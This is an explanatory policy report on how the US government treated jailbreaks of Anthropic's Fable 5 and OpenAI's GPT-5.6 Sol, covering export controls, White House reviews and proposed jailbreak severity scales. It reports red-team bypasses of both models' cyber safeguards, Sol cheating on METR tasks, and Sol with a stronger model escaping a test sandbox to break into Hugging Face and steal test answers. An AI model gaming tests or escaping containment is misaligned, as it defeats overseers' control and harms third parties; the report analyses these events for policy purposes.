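"The same" could mean that one method worked on both models, or that both sets of safeguards had the same defect. There is no public evidence for either. UK AISI's methods are secret, and nobody has published a test of them on Fable 5, or of Amazon's rewording on the tasks that Sol is meant to block. Pliny claims to have one technique that works on every leading model, which would come closer to justifying "the same", but the claim came two weeks after the headline and nobody has confirmed it.

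The word "vulnerabilities" adds to the confusion because it can mean either weaknesses in a model's safeguards or flaws the model finds in other software. Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's test. That result is about what the models can do and doesn't show that their safeguards share a weakness.

### Forkast: "more severe"

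The strongest claim about severity by the end of July came from the news site Forkast. In *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, Callahan (2026) writes that UK AISI's findings suggest Sol's jailbreaks are "potentially more severe" than those in Fable 5. Just before that, Callahan writes that the government acted against Fable 5 over "similar" jailbreaks. The article quotes nobody to support either description, and Callahan's byline carries the label "Forkast mind" without explanation.

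The ranking is defensible, but the article doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Callahan mentions the long tasks that UK AISI completed but never compares them with what Amazon's researchers obtained.

Most of the other evidence in the article doesn't bear on the comparison. For example, Callahan cites the previously unknown flaws that Sol found for the security company Irregular. These show what a jailbreaker might gain, but they give no reason to rank Sol above Fable 5, because Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5's safeguards, was probably at least as good at building exploits.

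Callahan also cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person would need to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. Sol's was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted it as success. Callahan takes the gap as a sign that Sol tends to bypass constraints. But cheating is the model's own conduct, and a model prone to it could still resist jailbreaks well.

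The headline says that every agent built on GPT-5.6 inherited these hacking abilities and that "the Safeguards Keep Breaking". UK AISI got past the safeguards in every round, but Callahan doesn't mention that its testers had an inside view of them, which an ordinary attacker trying to find a universal jailbreak would lack. Developers building on GPT-5.6 can also attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the product's other users.

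Fortune made a claim close to Forkast's in the description it supplies to search engines and social networks, which says that the Sol jailbreaks "appear at least as severe" as those that led to the export controls. This is the best wording in any of the reports. It presents the comparison as a judgement from appearances and doesn't credit it to UK AISI, and the public evidence about what each jailbreak unlocked supports it. Officials who believed that Amazon's technique exposed Mythos-level hacking would still disagree, but they have published no evidence that it did.

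Calling Sol's jailbreak "more severe" also doesn't mean that its safeguards were weaker overall. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but its attacks on Fable 5 and Sol failed. Sol wasn't unbreakable, since UK AISI had already shown that experts with an inside view could break it. Fable 5 and Sol were both much harder to break than the other two models in FAR.AI's test, but the results don't show which of them was harder.

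### What the shorter accounts left out

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, covered the finding in its 21 July newsletter, *AISN #77*, but did not compare the severity of the two cases. The newsletter says that UK AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks "within hours" and that OpenAI says it addressed them before the release. Both claims slightly overstate what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI said that the testers "often" needed only hours, and that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks, which leaves open whether it succeeded.

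The newsletter and Forkast also dropped details that change how serious the finding looks:

| Detail in the system card | Kahn (with Forlini) | Callahan | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some jailbreaks completed long agentic tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testers often needed only hours | Yes | No | Yes, without "often" |
| Testers had an inside view of the safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI worked on the reported jailbreaks | Yes | No, only its automated search and continued testing | Yes, as "addressed" |
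| UK AISI expected to find more | Yes | No | No |

Leaving out the testers' inside view overstates the risk, because it makes the jailbreaks look easier for a criminal to find than the evidence shows. Leaving out UK AISI's warning understates it, because a reader of the newsletter would think that OpenAI had dealt with the problem. The newsletter covered the finding in one sentence of a long round-up, so it had to omit some details, but "OpenAI says it worked on fixes, and the testers expect to find more" would have been barely longer.

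### Claims about unequal treatment

Well before reporters knew of the Sol jailbreaks, they were asking why the government had singled out Anthropic. In mid-June CyberScoop noted that the Commerce Department's order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and patching flaws. On 22 June, while the export controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, and said it was unclear why OpenAI could go ahead.

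Both comparisons were about the models' abilities, and neither involved a jailbreak of an OpenAI model. The CyberGym scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Mythos 5 stood out in building exploits, not on that benchmark, so a model could match its score and still be far less dangerous. Still, Axios was right that the government hadn't explained the difference between the two companies.

On 2 July, a week before the Sol finding came out, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), called US AI policy "still a mess" in the headline of *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*. He later co-wrote the July comparison.

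Of the later accounts, Forkast's compares the two cases most directly. Callahan calls the difference a "policy asymmetry" and says it raises questions about when the state steps in. But Callahan wrongly says that the government disabled Fable 5, which Anthropic did itself in response to the order, and dates the end of the controls to 1 July, a day late. The article also omits the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested, which makes the contrast look starker than it was.

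The Center for AI Safety's newsletter says that the government's intervention over GPT-5.6 "mirrored" its earlier directive "asking" Anthropic to restrict its models. In fact, Anthropic received a legal order, whereas OpenAI received a request. The request also came before the public knew of any universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6, so the comparison doesn't show how the government responded to one. The newsletter's previous issue, *AISN #76*, was more careful, saying that the White House had reportedly asked for the staggered release because of cybersecurity concerns "similar" to those behind the export controls. "Similar" there describes the officials' concerns, not the jailbreaks themselves.

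### Replies and corrections

When Fortune asked about UK AISI's finding, OpenAI referred the reporters to its launch announcement, where it had written that "there is no such thing as perfect security" and that people would keep discovering new jailbreaks. It also pointed to its layered safeguards and its process for quickly fixing reported jailbreaks. This response is consistent with the system card, but OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed the comparison with Fable 5.

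UK AISI has published no response to the comparisons attributed to it, though it could have settled what its findings implied about the two models. The White House did not reply when Axios asked it about GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. No public White House statement on the July comparisons has come to light, nor has any correction to Fortune's headline.

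## How did the US government treat GPT-5.6 Sol?

The US government handled GPT-5.6 Sol through requests and meetings. Before the release, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved customers, and the company agreed. The Commerce Department's AI testers then evaluated the model, and OpenAI released it to the public after 13 days. The government is not known to have imposed export controls on Sol before or after OpenAI published UK AISI's finding.

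### The request

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration wanted the limit in place while it worked out how to test new models for security risks. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

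On 24 June, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive against Anthropic 12 days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such models. So the reported reason was mainly the model's hacking ability. No official is known to have cited a jailbreak of Sol, and OpenAI didn't disclose UK AISI's jailbreaks until two weeks later.

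According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with the administration since before Anthropic shut down Fable 5, and had shown officials what Sol could do.

### Who chose the customers?

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with roughly 20 unnamed customers, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). They could use Sol and two smaller related models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. Approved organisations could also use versions with looser safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

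It isn't clear how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's public post used the mildest wording: the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the company described sharing names with the government and getting its feedback. But Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, also wrote that the government had approved each partner.

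These accounts are compatible if OpenAI proposed the customers and gave access only to those the government accepted. In that case, the government had a veto in practice. None of the accounts mentions a customer whom officials rejected, so they don't show whether the government ever used that veto.

### The executive order behind it

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The second was to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

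- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports, including ABC News', often describe them as coming before its public release. The government would therefore see a model first, followed by the trusted partners and then the public. OpenAI followed roughly this sequence with Sol.

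But the framework didn't exist yet. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the agencies had until 1 August to design it. OpenAI released Sol to the public more than three weeks before that deadline, so the officials and the company were improvising. Quartz (2026) argued that they had also gone beyond the planned process, because a voluntary review had turned into a list of customers curated by the government. This is partly right. The order does provide for choosing partners together to get strong models to defenders early, but it doesn't mention officials approving each customer.

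### Was OpenAI free to refuse?

OpenAI was probably acting voluntarily in the legal sense. Trump's order places no duty on developers, and he wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No legal order to OpenAI about Sol has become public.

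However, the order's protection is limited. Trump ruled out using section 3 itself as a basis for licensing, but left federal agencies' existing legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore use export control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. If OpenAI had refused the request, the order wouldn't have stopped the Commerce Department from sending it a similar letter.

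When OpenAI agreed to the preview, its executives almost certainly knew that Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticised the June directive, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. No official is publicly reported to have told OpenAI what would happen if it refused. It seems that OpenAI was legally free to refuse but had strong reasons not to.

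### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI complied but said publicly that it didn't want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default". It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders who need them to protect computer systems. OpenAI said it had accepted a short-term limit because this seemed the best way to get a wider release within weeks. It also said that in the meantime it would help the administration develop the framework and a "repeatable process" for later models.

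In the staff memo reported by The Information, Altman said OpenAI had told the government that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 generally a couple of weeks later, and OpenAI did.

### What the government reviewed

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that also tested Fable 5's safeguards, did the testing, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The source added that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions. OpenAI also continued its own testing. Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the launch.

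According to Quartz, Altman named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as senior officials who were also involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. In remarks reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he said the company made "many changes" as a result, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

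Very little else about the review is public. CAISI is not known to have published any results for Sol. Its testers may have measured the model's hacking ability, tried to break its safeguards, or both. The "many changes" Altman mentioned could be major repairs or small adjustments, and neither Axios nor Quartz gives an example.

It is also unclear whether American officials knew about UK AISI's jailbreaks when they finished the review. It would have been natural for OpenAI to tell CAISI, but nobody has said publicly that it did. Either officials knew and let the release go ahead without any known objection to the jailbreaks, or they assessed Sol without the most worrying evidence about its safeguards.

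### Did anyone approve the release?

On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release the models on 9 July.

A White House official then objected to Axios' wording. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June executive order and said any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary. Axios added the statement to its story. But Quartz reported on 9 July that the administration had approved the release.

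OpenAI's position seems to have been in between. *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* (2026), from the news digest AInauten, reports that the company said the government had raised no objections, but doesn't quote the statement. OpenAI could have asked whether the government objected without conceding that it needed permission.

The White House official was right about the law, since OpenAI needed no licence to release Sol. But the official left out most of what had happened in the previous two weeks. White House offices had asked for the restriction, Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers, and Lutnick had reportedly wanted every relevant agency to approve the model. OpenAI then waited until the testing and meetings were over. More accurately, OpenAI sought the government's informal agreement and got it.

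Altman gave a commercial reason for cooperating. He said a company that wants broad access to a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". He also confirmed that OpenAI was still in talks with the administration about a possible government equity stake. Quartz reports no link between those talks and the review of Sol.

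### Was there ever an export control on Sol?

The June directive didn't cover Sol. Lutnick had sent it only to Anthropic, and Mayer Brown described the government's measures as "company-specific actions". To restrict Sol, the Commerce Department would have needed to send OpenAI a separate letter or write a general rule.

There is good evidence that it did neither over the summer. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators reviewed the government's recent actions on advanced models. They described the export controls on Anthropic in detail, but wrote only that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 "following discussions with the Administration". They were complaining about secretive and unpredictable restrictions, so they had good reason to mention a second set of export controls if they knew of one.

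These letters are private, so OpenAI could have received one without announcing it. But a requirement as broad as Anthropic's would have been hard to hide, because OpenAI would have had the same problem checking nationalities. Instead, OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July and released a new version for ChatGPT in August. The public evidence for the autumn is less direct, but no export control on Sol is known from those months either.

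A threat to impose export controls would leave less evidence than the controls themselves. The closest thing to a threat on record came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, at the House hearing in July. Rep. Ami Bera asked whether the government could really compel the next leading laboratory to come forward "voluntarily". According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

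He was warning the whole industry. S&P Global doesn't report him naming OpenAI, which had already gone through a review, and his condition was that companies cooperate before release. He didn't cite jailbreaks by testers as a reason to act against a model, although UK AISI's finding was public by 17 July, when S&P Global published its report.

The senators suspected that officials might be using such threats in private. They asked what legal authority the administration relied on when it told a developer to change a model, including cases where it raised "the prospect of an export control" if the developer refused. They also asked how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable weaknesses from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. Their questions were about policy, and they didn't allege that anyone had threatened OpenAI. No report has come to light that officials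 considered export controls on Sol, though the Washington Post reported such discussions about Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Less than two weeks after the public release, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment at the company. The models had acted on their own, without a jailbreak, and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

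The intrusion damaged OpenAI's safety claims more than a jailbreak found by testers would have. OpenAI had rated Sol below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but several safety specialists told Nolan that the attack seemed to meet the Critical definition. At that level, OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development until it has suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, one of the critics, acknowledged that the policy is vague enough to be open to dispute. It is also unclear how much of the attack Sol carried out and how much the stronger model did. OpenAI didn't answer the question about the threshold but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

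No US agency is known to have restricted Sol because of the intrusion. Nolan described OpenAI's internal review and outside criticism, but no government investigation. The senators responded politically, using the incident in their letter to argue that the federal government "cannot be passive". They also pointed out that strict safeguards had forced Hugging Face to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model, because the leading American models refused too many of the requests involved.

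### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The next known federal step came from the Federal Trade Commission, which confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The commission was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, among other things.

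A subpoena of this kind compels a company to hand over information. It doesn't establish that the company broke the law or limit who may use a model. OpenAI came under formal legal scrutiny in 2026, but the investigation also covered Anthropic and relied on laws unrelated to exports.

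## Was OpenAI held to the same standard as Anthropic?

OpenAI was probably not held to the same standard as Anthropic, if that standard is the one the June directive seems to imply. No official has published a rule for when a jailbreak justifies export controls, so any comparison has to start from what officials did in June. The most obvious rule implied by their actions applies to Sol at least as well as to Fable 5. A narrower rule would be consistent with both outcomes, but it depends on how a company responds to officials as well as on its model.

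### The rule behind the June directive

The broad rule would be that when someone finds a way around the cyber safeguards of a highly capable model, the government may cut off foreign access to it. White House adviser David Sacks came close to this in his public explanation. Lutnick's letter didn't, since he wrote about foreign military intelligence and left out cybersecurity. Callahan nevertheless relies on something like the broad rule in calling the outcomes a "policy asymmetry", and Sol seems to meet all of its conditions:

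| Condition | Fable 5 on 12 June | GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July | Met by Sol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is highly capable at hacking | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | "Mythos-like", according to a source of Axios | Probably |
| Someone has got past its cyber safeguards | Amazon and UK AISI | UK AISI, in every round | Yes |
| The government knows | Amazon told officials on 11 June | OpenAI published the finding | Yes, by 9 July at the latest |
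| Foreigners can use the model | On public sale | On public sale | Yes |

Taken literally, the rule gave Lutnick grounds to send OpenAI a letter on 9 July, but the government hadn't applied it literally to Anthropic either. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that UK AISI had a working jailbreak for single hacking questions, and no official publicly objected. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, outside experts were still trying to find a universal jailbreak.

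For a while, officials reportedly went much further and demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Myle reported in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that experts warned this demand would halt the release of every frontier model. Sol would have failed such a test at release, because UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. But Fable 5 came back without passing it, so officials had apparently dropped the demand before OpenAI released Sol.

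The broad rule is also too vague to decide harder cases. It leaves open whether a bypass still counts once the developer has worked on fixing it, and whether a bypass found by invited testers with inside information counts as much as one that any customer could come across. If governments restricted models because invited testers had broken them, developers would have a good reason to stop inviting testers, or at least to stop publishing the results.

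It is also unclear how capable a model has to be to prompt export controls. One official said in June that no other model surpassed the level set by Mythos. Sol did about as well as Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated network but was probably worse at building exploits, so whether it reached that level depends on which skill officials care about. The June executive order leaves the threshold to classified tests.

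Another problem with any rule based on bypasses is that each company decides what its safeguards block. Under OpenAI's looser policy for Sol, Amazon's researchers might not have needed to reword their request. A regulator who counted bypasses without asking what help they unlocked would favour the company that blocked less.

A narrower rule would let officials cut off a model if it is on public sale, has a known bypass that hasn't been fixed, and its developer won't withdraw it when asked. Fable 5 met all three conditions on 12 June. Sol didn't on 9 July, since OpenAI had at least worked on the reported jailbreaks and nobody has reported that officials asked OpenAI to withdraw it. This rule is reasonable, but it is a reconstruction after the fact. It also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which was never on public sale.

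### Timing and repairs

Timing is the simplest explanation for the different outcomes. Officials heard of Amazon's finding after Fable 5 had customers, so they could only ask Anthropic to withdraw the model or force it to. OpenAI hadn't released Sol yet, so it faced a delay, which is easier for a company to accept than a recall.

However, Fable 5 had also gone through a government review. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department and CAISI reportedly tested it before release, and Anthropic was "not told not to deploy". Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, much as OpenAI did with Sol in June. Above all, timing can't explain the difference in treatment after 9 July, when Sol was on public sale and anyone could read about its jailbreaks.

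OpenAI's repairs might explain that later period. The company had worked on the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, while Anthropic had no fix for Amazon's technique when the June directive arrived. But OpenAI didn't claim that every repair had succeeded. CAISI researchers tested Anthropic's new safeguards, and Anthropic reported their favourable opinion on the day the controls ended. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published anything similar about the repairs to Sol, though CAISI may have checked them privately.

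OpenAI also had far more time. It went through several rounds of attack and repair with UK AISI, whereas Anthropic's side says officials gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Four House members asked in a letter released by the Office of Congressman Liccardo (2026) whether the Commerce Department had given the developer "an opportunity to remedy any issues" before issuing the directive. If it hadn't, OpenAI's better record on repairs was partly a result of gentler treatment, so that record can't fully justify the difference in treatment.

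### Cooperation and hostility

Fox Business reported a feeling within the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging "on a deeper level". Before the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI had shown officials what Sol could do. It also agreed to the limited preview and sent technical experts to Washington. The controls on Anthropic ended after it also sent engineers and made commitments about future models.

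This is the best-documented explanation, although the officials who gave it were also defending their own decision. Anthropic's side denies that the company refused to fix anything, and Anthropic says it had spent ten weeks working closely with the government on the approach behind the June executive order. The two companies also received very different demands. OpenAI had to postpone a public launch by about two weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product within hours over a finding it considered minor. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have complied with a demand like the one Anthropic received.

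If the government based its decision on how well each company cooperated, it was judging the companies more than their models. This is somewhat reasonable, because a cooperative developer may fix the next flaw sooner. But a foreign intelligence service that has found a jailbreak can use it whether or not the developer cooperates.

*美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes the difference to a dispute over control. It says OpenAI accepts the government as the final source of legitimacy and objects only to permanent approval requirements. Anthropic, it says, insists on the final say over how customers use its models, which is why it fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

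That earlier dispute makes hostility another plausible explanation. A federal judge later found that the administration had violated Anthropic's rights during the dispute. However, the government reportedly let Fable 5 launch, lifted the controls after 18 days and also intervened with OpenAI. Hostility more likely made officials less patient with Anthropic than caused the directive by itself.

Officials may instead have favoured OpenAI. The company had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which Kahn noted could improve its relations with the administration. But other leading AI companies would give up similar stakes under the proposal, and no public evidence connects it to the decision to let Sol go ahead.

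### Secret evidence and the cost of a shutdown

The government may have known something about Fable 5 or its users that it has never published. The reported suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak hints at this, as do the complaints about Mythos customers. If officials were mainly worried about who had access, they could have treated the two companies differently for reasons unrelated to the strength of their safeguards.

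But there is little evidence for this explanation. When Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the June directive in Congress, he mentioned an evaluation but didn't describe any results. CAISI normally publishes information about models' capabilities and could have helped settle the question, but Gizmodo reported in the week of Fable 5's launch that the White House had curbed the centre. Secret evidence may exist, but outsiders can't test it, and the quick reversal suggests that any such evidence wasn't very alarming.

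The last explanation is that officials had learned how much a shutdown costs. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron called the decision "in some regards strictly nationalist", and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said democratic nations must have access to such models. Kahn wrote on 2 July that even temporary controls had shown customers, especially in Europe, that it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential. He added that American businesses were also talking more about open-source models, the best of which are Chinese. According to CyberScoop, five Democratic senators later pointed out that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist nearly doubled while the controls were in force. (One share price can rise for many reasons.)

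These costs gave the government a strong reason to leave Sol alone after 9 July. But no official has said they influenced the decision, and OpenAI's talks with the administration had started before the Fable 5 shutdown, so officials may have preferred the gentler approach anyway. Kessler also told Congress in July that his bureau still had tools to limit the spread of models, which doesn't suggest that he regretted the shutdown.

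Timing and cooperation explain most of what happened before Sol's public release. The most likely reason the government didn't act afterwards seems to be the harm another shutdown would have caused, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

### Selective enforcement or the same caution?

Callahan most directly alleges unequal treatment. Some members of Congress raised the same suspicion before the Sol finding. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told CyberScoop in June that he was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's "antipathy to this company". The House members' letter asked whether the Commerce Department had evaluated all models "against the same standard". Office of Congressman Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) lists the signatories as Democrats Sam Liccardo and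 Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin.

The five senators who wrote to the administration in August came closer to saying that there was no standard than to alleging selective enforcement, in which officials apply an existing standard to only one company. They described an "unpredictable approach" in their letter, according to Fortune (2026), and Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) mentioned "haphazard responses" to both companies' models.

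Kahn had said much the same in his 2 July column. He described "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models, which the government officially denied having, with rules that officials were apparently making up as they went along. He wrote this a week before OpenAI published UK AISI's finding, so he wasn't comparing the jailbreaks. But his description fits the evidence better than the charge of selective enforcement does, because officials changed their demands even while dealing with Anthropic alone.

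Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote a week after the shutdown that nobody outside knew whether the administration had acted from national security concerns, "disdain for Anthropic" or both. He thought the chaos might be useful if it pushed governments to write clear rules.

Others treat the two interventions as one policy. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* presents Sol's limited preview as part of a recent pattern of the government controlling the launch of the strongest models. The newsletter writer exploringchatgpt, in *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, says "the same logic" applied to OpenAI's model as to Anthropic's two. The Center for AI Safety expected government involvement to become normal for future releases. On this view, the preview was a milder form of the caution behind the June directive. That is a fair description of June, when officials worried about both models' hacking skills,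 but it doesn't explain why a published universal jailbreak led to no visible response in July.

A third group thinks the state shouldn't have stepped in over Fable 5 at all. It includes Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, Alex Stamos and the signatories of his open letter. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, called the shutdown reckless in an article for Transformer and argued that openness helps defenders more than attackers. They all wrote in June, so extending their views to Sol takes some guesswork. Krikorian's argument would apply to Sol too, but Moussouris's would apply only in part, because she defended Amazon's requests as defensive work, whereas UK AISI's testers got Sol to carry out long exploit-development tasks. It would therefore be consistent to oppose the June directive and still want a government to act on the Sol finding.

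### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft severity scale is the most detailed published proposal for judging such cases. It runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers add up points on its four criteria. They may then raise the result, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous output, but may not lower it.

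If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0. UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol would almost certainly rate higher, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about how much effort they took for anyone to work out the exact level. An official using the scale would therefore have been more concerned about OpenAI in July than about Anthropic in June.

The scale would not necessarily have led to controls on Sol. Anthropic wrote it to help developers and governments discuss how severe a jailbreak is, and it sets no level at which a government should restrict a model. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but neither case was close to that severe.

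The scale would not have settled the argument in June either, because officials and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon's technique unlocked and so would have scored it differently. Someone independent would have to do the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, criticises AI companies for contesting the severity of reported jailbreaks and setting their own timetables for fixing them. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers, but he says it gets no guarantee that they will act on its findings.

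Anthropic invited other companies to help develop the scale, but OpenAI wasn't among the first partners, which Kahn thought might show how little the two rivals trust each other. A scale designed by Anthropic's partners is also harder to apply equally to OpenAI, its main competitor.

Anthropic and the White House were reportedly discussing similar benchmarks in June. Politico, as quoted by Transformer, listed the extent of the bypass, the capabilities it exposed and its practical consequences. UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol would again rank as more serious than Amazon's finding on the first two. The ranking on the third is less clear, because Fable 5's flaw was open to the public but unlocked little.

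### The government's framework

OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" for releasing future models, which covers who reviews a model and when. Such a process could have given both companies the same notice and the same time to fix problems. But without criteria for judging jailbreaks, officials could still follow the same steps and reach different decisions.

The government finished the voluntary framework required by the June executive order around the start of August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped for more consistency, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). But the White House decided to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*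 (2026) and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the framework would have treated the two cases alike. Both models would presumably have gone through the same kind of review before release if both had crossed the classified threshold. Section 3 of the executive order covers access to models before release, so it contains no public guidance on what should happen when someone finds a flaw three days after launch.

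Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, adds that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system". She says a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. If so, the framework could make reviews more regular but still leave the final decision to officials' discretion.

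In September both companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls. Both companies have at least made the same promises, but "morally binding" promises give neither a legal claim to equal treatment.

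### Proposals for a law

Anthropic wants Congress to go further, with rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". According to Gao, the company favours mandatory testing and would let the government block high-risk releases. OpenAI wants a single federal security standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic would keep state laws unless Congress passes something equally strong. MeriTalk reported that the five senators also called for a "statutory framework".

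There are also proposals for independent oversight. Bessent suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, proposed that government-certified auditors check companies against their own safety frameworks. Companies that passed would get some protection from liability and could sell to the government. Ball has an interest in the outcome, since Transformer reported in June that he was joining OpenAI. His plan would make the process more predictable, but companies with different frameworks could pass while blocking different things, which already made Fable 5 and Sol hard to compare.

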